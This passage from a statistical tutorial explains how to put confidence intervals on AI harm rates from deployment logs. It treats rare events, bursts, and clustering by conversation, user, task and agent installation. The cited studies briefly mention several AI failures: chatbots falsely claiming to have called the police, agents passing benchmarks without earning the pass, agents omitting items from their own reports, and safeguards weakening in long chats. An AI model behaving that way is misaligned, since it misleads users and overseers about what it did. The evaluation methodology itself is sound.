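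| 0.5 | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.1% | 93.0% | 89.6% |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | 93.9% | 92.2% | 81.2% | 71.1% |
| 0.95 | 94.7% | 93.0% | 89.8% | 74.5% | 62.2% |

The methods with wider intervals also had lower power. At a correlation of 0.5, with all tests adjusted to the same size, power was 38% with four batches, 44% with self-normalization and 56% with eight batches.

These results probably overstate how well the batch method would cover a harm rate. In this design, strong correlation also makes some batches much more informative than others, which makes the t-interval conservative and offsets the coverage lost to dependence between batches. A harm rate is estimated without regressors, so it would not have this offset. In Shao's hardest case, with 50 observations and a correlation of 0.8, the means of neighbouring quarters would have a correlation of about 0.25. Ibragimov and Müller find that a four-batch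 test with equal variances rejects a true value more than 7.5% of the time once that correlation exceeds 0.18. The batch interval's coverage would therefore be below 92.5%, similar to the rough figure of 91% for self-normalization.

The results for a plain mean are still good. When neighbouring observations had a correlation of 0.5 and the noise was so heavy-tailed that its variance was infinite, coverage with 100 observations was 95.6% for four batches, 94.7% for eight and 93.1% for sixteen. With 1,000 observations, all three were above 95%. Subsampling on the 100-observation series gave coverage of 85% to 100%, depending on subsample length.

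The t-interval also allows the variance to change during the log, whereas self-normalization needs a single $\sigma$ for the whole log. Ibragimov and Müller rely on a theorem by Bakirov and Székely that a 95% t-interval keeps at least 95% coverage when it is computed from independent normal values with the same mean but different variances. If harms become burstier halfway through a log while the harm rate stays the same, the batch rates have unequal variances but the interval remains valid.

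The analyst does have to choose $q$, and Ibragimov and Müller show that choosing it from the data is unsafe. If a rule gains power by switching to more batches when the log looks well-behaved, its intervals must cover the true rate too rarely for some other process where the smaller number of batches would have given adequate coverage. For a long log with short bursts, fixing eight or sixteen batches in advance would give narrower intervals than self-normalization with little risk to coverage. If the dependence could last for days in a log of a few weeks, four batches are safer, but the interval will be wider than the self-normalized one.

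## What happens when harms are rare or absent?

If a log contains no harmful records, the block bootstrap and self-normalization both give an interval from 0 to 0. Every bootstrap block contains no harms, so every artificial log has a harm rate of zero and the simulated errors don't vary. In self-normalization, the running harm count never deviates from a constant rate, so the normalizer $W$ is zero. The usual formula and the batch t-interval also give an interval from 0 to 0.

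A zero-width interval at zero excludes every positive rate, so it is wrong unless harm is impossible. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which measures how often AI agents pass benchmark tasks without earning the pass, criticizes such an interval for implying "certainty simply because no events were observed".

Logs with a single harm also cause trouble. These are the upper ends of 95% intervals from a log of 10,000 records, including two methods designed for small counts:

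| Method | No harms | One harm |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0 | 0.030% |
| Block bootstrap (basic) | 0 | 0.020% |
| Self-normalization | 0 | 0.029% to 0.049% |
| Wilson | 0.038% | 0.057% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.037% | 0.056% |

The self-normalized limit is lowest when the harm falls in the middle of the log and highest when it falls at either end. The bootstrap limit is too low, because if the process rate were 0.03% and the records independent, 20% of logs would contain at most one harm.

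### Why the normal approximation fails

The theory behind both methods assumes that the process rate $p$ stays fixed as the log grows, so the number of harms grows without limit. When harms are rare, the expected number $\lambda=np$ may be small even in a large log. The harm count then approximately follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of $k$ harms is $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$.

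Chen and Röllin (2013), in *Approximating dependent rare events*, trace this result to Abraham de Moivre in 1712 and bound its error. For 10,000 independent records with a rate of 0.01%, the approximate probability of any event is within 0.0001 of the exact one. The Poisson distribution is close to normal only when $\lambda$ is large. With $\lambda=1$, the running total of $X_t-p$ falls slowly except for one or two upward jumps, so it does not resemble Brownian motion.

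In that example, a log contains no harm with probability $e^{-1}$, or 37%. Both methods then give an interval that excludes the true rate, so their coverage can't exceed 63%. A larger critical value wouldn't help, because the interval's width would still be zero.

A simulation in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) also had an expected count of one error per sample, with 20 texts and a classifier that was right 95% of the time. Nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula and from an ordinary bootstrap both had about 66% coverage, close to the 64% chance that a sample contains at least one error.

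### When rare harms come in bursts

Chen and Röllin show that even when harms make one another more likely, their count is still close to Poisson provided that its variance is close to its mean. In the Markov chain from the earlier examples, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring records, the variance is about four times the mean.

A compound Poisson distribution works better for such a chain. The number of bursts is Poisson, and each burst has a random length. *Compound Poisson and signed compound Poisson approximations to the Markov binomial law* (Čekanavičius and Vellaisamy, 2010) describes this distribution as a limit for two-state Markov chains. The burst lengths are then geometric, because the burst continues with the same probability after each harmful record.

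If the chain's harm rate drops to 0.01% and the correlation stays at 0.6, bursts still have a mean length of about 2.5, but a harmless record is followed by a harmful one with probability only 0.00004. A log of 10,000 records then has about 0.4 expected bursts and $0.4\times2.5=1$ expected harm. Čekanavičius and Vellaisamy quote an error bound under which the compound Poisson approximation gives the probability of any event to within about 0.0002.

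The log contains no harm with probability $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%, so neither method can have more than 33% coverage. Logs that do contain harm have three harmful records on average, which makes their average observed harm rate about three times too high.

For either kind of log, coverage can't exceed $1-e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the expected number of separate bursts of harm. The share of logs with no harms falls to 5% only when $m$ reaches about 3.

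### Intervals designed for small counts

A log with no harm still contains information about the process rate, because a high rate would probably have produced some harm. If the records are independent, the probability of seeing none in $n$ records is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a one-sided 95% upper limit,

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation $3/n$ is called the rule of three. Doctors use it for complications that haven't yet occurred, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes closely related problems in reliability engineering. For a log of 10,000 records with no harms, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the harm rate.

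*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to collections of prompts designed to elicit harmful outputs. Zero harms in 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate, or about one in 174. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight collections the paper reviews has 2,100.

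The Clopper–Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of harms. Its upper end is the rate at which a log would have a 2.5% chance of containing no more harms than were observed, and its lower end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of containing at least as many. If records are independent, the interval's coverage is at least 95% for every process rate, and often higher. For a log with no harms, the upper end of the two-sided interval is about $3.7/n$, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at that end instead of 5%.

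When a log contains no harms, the lower end of the confidence interval is always zero. For a single prompt, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound that can be above zero in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. They search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, provided that the judge labels the answers correctly. The method requires a fixed prompt and access to the model's internals, so it can't replace an interval for a deployment log.

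The Wilson interval starts from a test. For every candidate rate $p$, the analyst checks whether the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that $p$ implies:

$$n(\hat p-p)^2\le1.96^2\,p(1-p).$$

The 95% Wilson interval contains every candidate harm rate that the score test doesn't reject. For a log of $n$ interactions with no harms, it runs from 0 to $3.84/(n+3.84)$. The interval still has width because the test calculates the standard error from the candidate rate. The block bootstrap and self-normalization estimate variability entirely from the log, which contains no variation if there are no harms.

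Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, prefer the Wilson interval to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide in practice. In their simulations, the usual CLT-based interval and the ordinary bootstrap had coverage well below the stated level in small samples.

For the example with a process rate of 0.01% and 10,000 records, the Poisson and compound Poisson distributions give these coverages:

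| Nominal 95% interval | Independent records | Bursts, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Block bootstrap, self-normalization | at most 63% | at most 33% |
| Usual formula | 63% | 29% |
| Wilson | 92% | 85% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98% | 90% |

The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are much better than the others, but both assume independence, so their coverage falls when harms come in bursts. Relying on a log with no harms is also riskier than the table shows. Suppose the process rate is 0.03%, just above the rule-of-three limit. If records were independent, a log would contain no harms 5% of the time, as intended. With the bursty chain, this would happen 30% of the time, and the analyst would then report an upper limit below the process rate.

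### Adjusting for bursts and clusters

The rule of three still works if the analyst counts bursts. With no bursts in the log, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of bursts is three. Multiplying by the mean burst length $L$ and dividing by $n$ gives a limit on the harm rate of $3L/n$. For the Markov chain this is 0.075%, two and a half times the usual limit of $3/n$.

A log with no recorded harms of the kind being studied contains no information about $L$, however, so the analyst has to take $L$ from elsewhere, such as an earlier log or a more common category of harm, and assume that the same value applies.

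In the Markov chain, the effective sample size is 2,500, which would give an upper limit of $3/2{,}500=0.12\%$. This is higher than necessary because the effective sample size also accounts for variation in burst length, which doesn't affect the chance of seeing no bursts.

If the records fall into independent clusters, such as conversations, the analyst can count harmful clusters instead of harmful records. Suppose 10,000 records come from 1,000 independent ten-turn conversations, none of them harmful. The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.3% on the share of harmful conversations. This limit is valid however strongly the turns within a conversation are related. If some conversations are harmful, the analyst can apply Clopper–Pearson or Wilson intervals to the same counts.

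To convert the result to a rate per record, the analyst must again guess the size of an episode. If harmful conversations have one harmful turn on average, the limit on the record rate is 0.03%. With 2.5 harmful turns it is 0.075%, and if every turn is harmful it is 0.3%. The last figure is a safe limit when all conversations have the same length, but it can be too low if harmful conversations tend to be longer. The conversations must also be independent of one another, which depends on how the analyst defines the clusters.

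Another approach keeps the record as the unit but reduces the sample size in the Wilson formula. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) notes that the Wilson interval is easy to adapt to extra variation in the counts, because only the variance in its derivation has to change. In the burst example, using the true effective sample size of 2,500 instead of 10,000 raises the Wilson interval's coverage from 85% to 93%.

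For clusters of about $B$ records each, Anglin divides the number of records by the design effect,

$$1+\rho(B-1),$$

where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two records from the same cluster. *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) makes a similar adjustment to the Wilson interval. Anglin also multiplies the effective sample size by $(1.96/t)^2$, where $t$ is the critical value of the t-distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are clusters. With 20 clusters, this reduces it by another 12%.

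In Anglin's simulations, 5 to 50 people each wrote about 30 texts, and the true rate was 90%. When the texts were treated as independent, the Agresti–Coull interval, a simplified version of Wilson's, covered the true rate only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, adjusting for the design effect raised coverage to 93.0%, and the t-correction brought it to 94.7%.

Those results don't apply directly to rare harms, because $\rho$ has to be estimated too. An empty log has no variation between or within clusters, so the estimate of $\rho$ is zero divided by zero. With one or two harms, the estimate can be computed but is close to useless. A related problem is that the clustered standard error that Bowyer and colleagues test is zero when every outcome is the same.

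Anglin's adjusted bootstrap avoids a zero-width interval by adding an artificial person with one success and one failure before resampling. The equivalent for a log would be an artificial burst, but the analyst would have to choose its length, and the upper limit would be roughly proportional to that length.

### How AI safety papers use these intervals

Several AI safety papers from 2026 use Wilson or Clopper–Pearson intervals for rates near zero. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests AI models that control robots, uses Wilson intervals because they are narrower than Clopper–Pearson intervals and remain stable near 0 and 1. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) uses Wilson intervals to plan how many trials to run. With zero false alarms, the upper limit is 0.0384% for 10,000 trials and about 3.7% for 100.

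These papers often sample the same prompt many times. The runs can be independent, but the interval then applies only to that prompt. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots the same account of an injury after a fight, 30 times in each setting. None of the models asked whether the user was safe when accessed through the developers' APIs. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 30 is 0 to 11.4%, but the paper warns that its intervals don't support conclusions about other scenarios.

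*Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) studies chatbots that claim to have taken protective actions they can't perform, such as calling the police. With 100 sessions per condition, a count of zero gives an interval from 0 to 3.7%. Each condition used only one wording, so, as Lee acknowledges, the results can't fully separate the effect of a condition from that of its wording.

Pooling repeated runs from different prompts creates the opposite problem, because the interval treats related runs as separate evidence. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals for single rates. Its intervals for differences between rates assume that episodes are independent, although the rates pool three repetitions of the experiment. The paper separately checks whether each difference has the same direction in all three repetitions.

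Two papers outside AI safety show how much this can matter. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) studies how language models play strategic games, using repeated trials that share a prompt and a game. Resampling whole groups of trials gave wider intervals than the Wilson method, by a median factor of 4.1 for individual models and a factor of 7.6 for the pooled result. Widening an interval by a factor of 4.1 is equivalent to losing about 94% of the sample. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) describes its own Wilson intervals as "anti-conservative" when answers to the same prompt are related, and uses intervals that resample prompts for its main comparisons.

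Dependence between documents can also undermine an audit that finds nothing. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that 2,995 documents without a false alarm are enough to put the false-alarm rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but warns that shared authors or related prompts can invalidate the calculation.

### How many harms the large-sample methods need

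A common rule of thumb allows the normal approximation when the expected number of events is at least 5 or 10. This is too lenient for a rare harm. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculated the exact coverage of the usual 95% interval for independent data. With 6.8 expected events and a rate of 0.01%, the coverage was 90.4%.

Coverage also moves up and down as the sample grows, because the count can take only whole-number values. McGrath and Burke therefore looked for the sample size beyond which it stays within a given distance of 95%. For rates of 0.1% and below, the usual interval needs about:

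- 18 expected events to stay within three percentage points
- 28 to stay within two
- 74 to stay within one.

These figures assume independent events and the usual formula. They are probably minimums for block-bootstrap and self-normalized intervals, which also have to account for how the harms cluster. For these intervals, the analyst should count independent episodes instead of harmful records. The earlier Markov log with a 1% harm rate held about as much information as 25 independent harms, so its coverage should be two or three percentage points off. This agrees with the rough figure of 93% for a bootstrap with blocks of 50.

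Even very large logs can contain too few of the rarest harms for a precise estimate. Williams and colleagues reported a rate of unsafe assistance on self-harm of 3.7 per 100,000 turns for ChatGPT, which corresponds to about 26 flagged turns among 700,000. At a rate of 0.01%, it takes 740,000 independent records to expect 74 harms. If harms cluster as they do in the Markov chain, the same precision requires about three million records.

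## Do conversations and agent runs meet the methods' conditions?

A chatbot log can meet the conditions for the block bootstrap and self-normalization if each conversation is a small part of the log and few people come back. If the same people return throughout the log, their conversations are dependent across its whole length, and neither method accounts for that dependence. Agent runs that start fresh have no meaningful time order, and agents that keep a memory can settle at different harm rates.

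Many logs also label each record with its conversation, user or task. Analysts can usually get a more reliable interval by treating records that share a label as one unit than by inferring the dependence from the order of the records.

### How harm changes during a conversation

The turns of a conversation share a user, a topic and a growing transcript that the model takes as input for each answer. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

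Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *DelusionEval*. They had newer models write the next reply in chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. When they added 350 earlier messages to the context, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Each extra 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 percentage points and claims of a relationship with the user by about 6, but had no clear effect on sycophancy or on help with causing harm.

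Some problems are more common at the start of a conversation. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, studied 777,453 English conversations from 2023 on sites for trying out and comparing chatbots. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 4.03% of first user messages and 3.25% of later ones. Jailbreak attempts came mostly at the start, while insults and threats built up over a session. These rates cover only what users wrote, and Zeng, Hasan and He warn against treating them as typical of deployed systems. Sharma and colleagues found escalation in reality distortion, but users' reliance on Claude for moral judgments or personal decisions mostly stayed at the same level throughout a conversation.

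A log can be stationary even if the harm rate changes over the turns of a conversation. On a busy service, some conversations are starting while others are on their fiftieth turn, and if that mix stays the same, so does the chance that the next record is harmful. The trend would make the log non-stationary on launch day, when every conversation is new, or if the log were one very long conversation.

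Harmful turns also tend to follow one another. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that signs of risk can be spread across messages and become clear only over time. A judge that labels one turn at a time could miss such cases, so the analyst may have to label whole conversations.

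### Harm per turn, per conversation and per user

The choice of unit changes the rate as well as the interval. A rate per turn is the share of answers that are harmful. A rate per conversation is usually the share of conversations with at least one harmful answer, so it depends on how long conversations are. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, 9.6% of ten-turn conversations and 39.5% of fifty-turn conversations would contain at least one. Similarly, the share of users who receive a harmful answer is higher over a month than over a week.

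In Zeng and colleagues' data, at least one of two detectors flagged 4.96% of user turns and 6.82% of conversations. Conversations averaged only 1.9 user turns, and flagged conversations averaged about 1.4 flagged turns. *ShareChat* (2025) found a toxic model response in 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations from five platforms, depending on the detector.

A few heavy users can dominate a rate per conversation. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Among people who asked for fiction, 2% of users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Fiction made up 34% of all conversations but only 7.1% when the sample contained one conversation per user. The toxicity rate was 17% per conversation, but it would probably be much lower with one conversation per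 user, because 71% of the conversations labelled toxic were fiction.

Conversation length can matter as much as the number of conversations. The logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of 82 per conversation, but the median is 14. Messages expressing romantic interest predicted that the conversation would continue more than twice as long. If harmful conversations run longer, they get more weight in a per-turn rate than in an average of per-conversation rates. Both rates are reasonable targets, but a confidence interval for one gives little information about the other.

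### A million interleaved turns

Suppose a service handles 1,000 conversations at once and answers them in rotation. Each conversation has ten turns, and when one ends, another takes its place. Any two turns of the same conversation have a correlation of 0.3, and turns of different conversations are unrelated. The log lists one million turns in time order, from about 100,000 conversations. (All these numbers are invented.)

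Each turn is related to nine others, so the long-run variance is

$$1+9\times0.3=3.7$$

times its value for independent records. The usual 95% interval is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{3.7}=1.92$, which gives it about 69% coverage.

The block bootstrap can't correct this unless its blocks are very long. Consecutive turns of a conversation are 1,000 rows apart, but an analyst who follows the $n^{1/3}$ rule without working out its constant would use blocks of 100 rows. No such block contains two turns of the same conversation, so the bootstrap treats the records as independent.

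| Block length (rows) | Average variance factor recovered (true value 3.7) | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 90% |
| 22,000 | 3.2 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 91% |

If the covariances are known, the full formula gives a best block length of about 22,000 rows. The Politis–White selector would probably stop immediately, because the first 999 autocorrelations are all zero.

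In this simplified example, an analyst who checked lag 1,000 would find a correlation of 0.27. Real users reply at irregular intervals, which would spread the same total covariance over roughly 9,000 lags, at an average correlation of about 0.00015 per lag. The sampling error of an autocorrelation from a million records is about 0.001, so the dependence would not be visible in a plot of the autocorrelations, even though the usual interval still had only 69% coverage.

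Self-normalization doesn't need a block length, but it does need a log much longer than the dependence. In a log of a million rows, its normalizer gives nearly full weight to lags of a few thousand rows, so its coverage is about 95%. Each conversation here stretches over nearly 10,000 rows, so shorter logs would lower the coverage. It would be about 93% in a log of 50,000 rows and 89% in one of 20,000, by the same rough method as for Shao's short series.

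If twice as many people use the service in the same week, the log has twice as many rows and related turns are twice as far apart, so a conversation still takes up the same share of the log. The $n^{1/3}$ rule makes blocks only 26% longer, so each block covers an even smaller part of a conversation's span.

### Resampling whole conversations

An analyst who knows which turns belong together can avoid the problem of distance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for benchmarks with groups of related questions. If conversation $c$ has $m_c$ turns, of which $H_c$ are harmful, the squared standard error of the rate per turn is

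$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\left(H_c-\hat p\,m_c\right)^2 .$$

The term in brackets is the number of harms in a conversation minus the number expected at the overall rate. Expanding the square gives a product for every pair of turns in the same conversation, however far apart they are in the log. The formula leaves out pairs from different conversations, on the assumption that conversations are independent. It makes no assumption about how turns within a conversation are related, so harm can rise, fall or come in bursts.

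Miller found that the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage.

The cluster bootstrap does the same thing by resampling. The analyst builds an artificial log by drawing as many conversations as the real log contains, with replacement, and keeping all the turns of each one. Dividing the artificial log's total harms by its total turns gives one rate, and repeating this a few thousand times gives the interval. The number of turns varies between artificial logs, as it should when the number in a real log also depends partly on chance.

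For the million-turn log with a 1% harm rate, the usual interval extends 0.020 percentage points to each side. The cluster interval extends 0.038 points and has about 95% coverage. A self-normalized interval has similar coverage but extends 0.049 points on average. With 100,000 conversations, the analyst can estimate the variance accurately, so there is no reason to use the wider interval.

Sorting the log by conversation would also fix the block bootstrap. With each conversation's ten turns adjacent, blocks of 100 rows recover a factor of 3.6 and give almost 95% coverage. Keeping the conversations in order of starting time also preserves some of the dependence between neighbouring conversations, which the cluster formula ignores.

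Conversations of unequal length increase the variance further. The design effect, $1+\rho(B-1)$, still gives the variance factor if $B$ is the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. If half the conversations have two turns and half have 18, the average length is still ten, but $B$ is 16.4 and the factor rises from 3.7 to 5.6. The cluster formula accounts for unequal lengths automatically, although a few very long conversations can make its estimate noisy.

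Large-sample cluster intervals also become unreliable when there are few clusters. For small benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate $\theta$. The number of successes in a cluster of $N_t$ questions then has the distribution

$$\text{BetaBin}\left(N_t,\;d\theta,\;d(1-\theta)\right).$$

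A small $d$ means that clusters differ a lot. The correlation between two records in a cluster is $1/(d+1)$, so a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a $d$ of about 2.3. For a log with many thousands of conversations, this model is hardly necessary.

### When users must be the clusters

Clustering by conversation fails if one person's conversations are related. Someone may return to the same obsession every evening, or the chatbot may remember earlier sessions. Moore, Mock and colleagues did not include such memory in their tests, but note that it could materially change how models behave.

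Even a weak link between conversations can matter. Suppose now that only 1,000 people produced the million turns. Each had 100 conversations, spread evenly through the log. Turns in the same conversation still have a correlation of 0.3, and turns in different conversations of the same person have one of 0.02. The variance factor becomes

$$1+9\times0.3+990\times0.02=23.5 .$$

| Nominal 95% interval | Coverage if conversations are unrelated | Coverage with 1,000 returning users |
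|---|---|---|
| Usual formula, or blocks of 100 rows | 69% | 31% |
| Blocks of 22,000 rows | 93% | 52% |
| Clusters of conversations | 95% | 56% |
| Self-normalization | 95% | 64% |
| Clusters of users | 95% | 95% |

Self-normalization fails because the normalizer measures only how much the running harm rate moves during the log. If the 1,000 people happen to include unusually many who elicit harmful answers, the running rate is too high from the first day to the last. Because it doesn't move, the normalizer stays small, and logging the same people for longer doesn't fix this.

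Whether this is an error depends on which harm rate the analyst wants. For next week's rate among the same 1,000 people, the mix of users is fixed, and both self-normalization and conversation clusters have about the right coverage. If people come back and the analyst wants a rate for a wider or changing population, the clusters must be users. With only five conversations per person, the error would be smaller: the variance factor would be 4.5, and conversation clusters would have 92% coverage.

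Studies of delusional chats already calculate uncertainty at the participant level. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, with data from only 19 users, clusters its standard errors by participant. The bootstrap in *DelusionEval* resamples participants and then conversations within each participant. Resampling participants would be enough, because each one is drawn with all their conversations, and the second step tends to widen the interval somewhat. With 18 participants, however, any large-sample interval is rough. Replacing 1.96 with the t-value of 2.11 helps a little, but the participants contributed between 3 and 99 stretches of conversation each, so a few of them strongly influence the estimate.

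Clustering by user also requires reliable identities. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) could use logins and cookies for its Microsoft Copilot data but had only scrambled IP addresses for WildChat. It removed 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, along with their 677,000 conversations, and still advises caution about user-level results. Gupta and colleagues worried instead that one person might appear under several addresses. They merged addresses in the same region that sent similar prompts, which reduced 12,947 addresses to about 10,000 estimated users.

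Splitting one person's records into several clusters leaves out real dependence and makes the interval too narrow. Merging unrelated people into one cluster mainly reduces precision, so an analyst in doubt should merge, provided that many clusters remain.

Different users can also be related through the text they send. Of the flagged turns that Zeng and colleagues found, 37.4% exactly repeated an earlier one, and 191 came from a single jailbreak template. If people copy prompts from one another, a new template can raise the harm rate across many user clusters at once. A change that affects all users, such as a model update, can do the same.

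### Agent runs that start fresh

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages. If every run begins from the same state, with no memory of earlier runs, one run can't influence the next. Runs of the same task are still related, because some tasks give the agent many more opportunities to cause harm than others.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) divides the variation in repeated runs into differences between tasks and inconsistency within each task. The share due to differences between tasks is the intraclass correlation $\rho$, so the design effect applies here too, with tasks as the clusters. Suppose the harm rate is 1%, $\rho$ is 0.3, and the analyst does 10,000 runs. Running 10,000 tasks once each gives a standard error of 0.10 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks and ten runs each it is 0.19, and with 100 tasks and 100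 runs each it is 0.55. Even an unlimited number of runs on the same 100 tasks would only reduce the standard error to 0.54.

The order of the runs is arbitrary. A computer may finish one task before starting the next, rotate through the tasks or run them all at once, and none of this affects how much the runs reveal about the harm rate. But a self-normalized interval depends on the order. Take an invented log of ten tasks with 100 runs each, in which one task always ends in harm and the others never do. The harm rate is 10%, and the half-width of the interval depends on how the analyst sorts the log:

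| Order of the 1,000 runs | Half-width of the self-normalized interval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One task after another, harmful task first | 35 |
| One task after another, harmful task fifth | 18 |
| Random order | about 2.4 on average |
| Rotation through the ten tasks | 0.4 |

The block bootstrap's results also depend on the order of the data, while clustering by task gives the same answer in any order. A t-interval from the ten task rates has a half-width of 23 percentage points, and even that interval is doubtful because one task produced all the harm.

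All of this applies when the ten tasks represent a larger set of tasks the agent could face. If the analyst cares only about these ten, the differences between them are not sampling error, and the rate of 10% is almost exact. Miller derives formulas for the first case, treating benchmark questions as a random draw from a much larger set.

Sessions of deployed agents can also be clustered. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) studied agent sessions in software repositories using measures it calls divergence, omission and repair. The measures' intraclass correlations within a repository were 0.155, 0.082 and 0.153, and the paper clusters its standard errors by repository. With 20 sessions in each repository (an illustrative number), these seemingly small correlations would multiply the variance by 3.9, 2.6 and 3.9.

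An analyst can't safely borrow such a correlation from another study, because it depends on how much the groups differ as well as on how consistent the agent is. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which it compared configurations of an agent system on an astronomy task. Almost all the runs used the same weak specialist model, so the configurations scored nearly the same, and the paper calculates that telling them apart would take far more runs than on other tasks. The paper also separates out runs that finish without really attempting the task. A harm log needs a similar distinction, because an agent that gives up early may have a low harm rate for that reason alone.

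Grouping actions by episode (one agent's shift on a queue of tickets) can widen intervals that are too narrow, but it can't correct a biased estimate. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) compares several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. When simulated faults deleted 12 consecutive actions at a time, the 95% intervals had only about 56% coverage on office tasks. Widening the intervals to reflect the variation between episodes raised coverage to 95.2%, but made them 2.5 to 3 times as wide. Coverage was 89.4% on a set of longer episodes. In a different test, all the logs of an episode shared one randomly drawn loss rate, and the wider interval raised coverage only from 43% to 50%, because that kind of loss biases the estimate itself.

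Related runs can easily look independent, as Theodoro's main test shows. The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, and the paper gives a Wilson interval of 94.4% to 98.5% for the coverage. Theodoro acknowledges that the Wilson interval treats the runs as independent, but each run replayed 24 sessions from a pool of only 72, so different runs shared many sessions.

### Agents that settle at different rates

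Early events can influence how an agent with lasting memory behaves later. One installation might try an unsafe shortcut, save a note that it worked, and keep using it, while another might save a user's complaint and avoid the shortcut from then on. The same software can then have different harm rates across installations.

Suppose half of all installations settle at a harm rate of 0% and half at 2%. The average over installations is 1%, but no single log approaches it. After 10,000 records, the usual interval for an installation at 2% would typically run from about 1.7% to 2.3%. A self-normalized interval would also be centred on 2% but somewhat wider. An installation at 0% would record no harms. More records would narrow each interval around that installation's own rate rather than the 1% average.

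Statisticians call a process ergodic if the average of one long series always converges to the same value. This process isn't ergodic, but it can still be stationary. Before anyone knows which kind of installation a log comes from, every record has the same 1% chance of being harmful. The process fails the weak dependence condition because any two records from one installation have a covariance of $0.01^2=0.0001$, or a correlation of about 0.01, however far apart they are. The covariances therefore add up to infinity. A single log, even one with ten million records, provides no more evidence about the 1% average than roughly 99 independent records would.

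No test of that log could reveal the problem, because once the installation has settled, its records vary independently around its own rate, and the sample autocovariances measure deviations from that rate. To detect the problem, the analyst has to compare the installation with others.

If the installations are independent, the analyst can compute a harm rate for each and put a t-interval around their mean. This is the batch-means calculation with separate installations in place of stretches of one log. If ten of 20 installations happen to be at 2%, the interval runs from 0.52% to 1.48%. Its coverage is about 96%, calculated from the binomial distribution of the number at 2%. Longer logs wouldn't narrow the interval much. Reducing its half-width to 0.1 percentage points would take almost 400 installations.

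Agents can also differ persistently without any memory. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) studies Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that, according to the paper, keep no memory between sessions. Ten of 30,528 accounts produced 20.5% of the posts and comments that the paper's classifier labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. Among those ten, the share of an account's output with these labels ranged from 23.6% to 99.1%. The differences presumably come from how people set up their agents.

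We can calculate the effect on an interval from the published counts. Of about 2.5 million posts and comments, 27.6% were unsafe, and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. If we cluster by account, the ten accounts that produced the most unsafe content are enough to raise the standard error to 0.93 points, about 33 times as much. When so few accounts contribute so much of the variance, even the cluster interval is an unreliable guide to what a different set of accounts would do.

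Accounts may not be independent either. Six of the ten had unsafe shares between 63.5% and 65.4%, which could mean they had the same operator or instructions. If so, the six should count as one cluster.

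## What if the harm rate changes while the log is being collected?

If the harm rate changes partway through a log, the process has no single rate for an interval to contain. A self-normalized interval becomes very wide and stops shrinking as the log grows. A block bootstrap with short blocks gives a narrow interval around the average for the period, which may not have been the rate at any particular time. Splitting the log at known changes avoids most of these problems, but unrecorded and gradual changes are harder to handle.

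### What changes during a deployment

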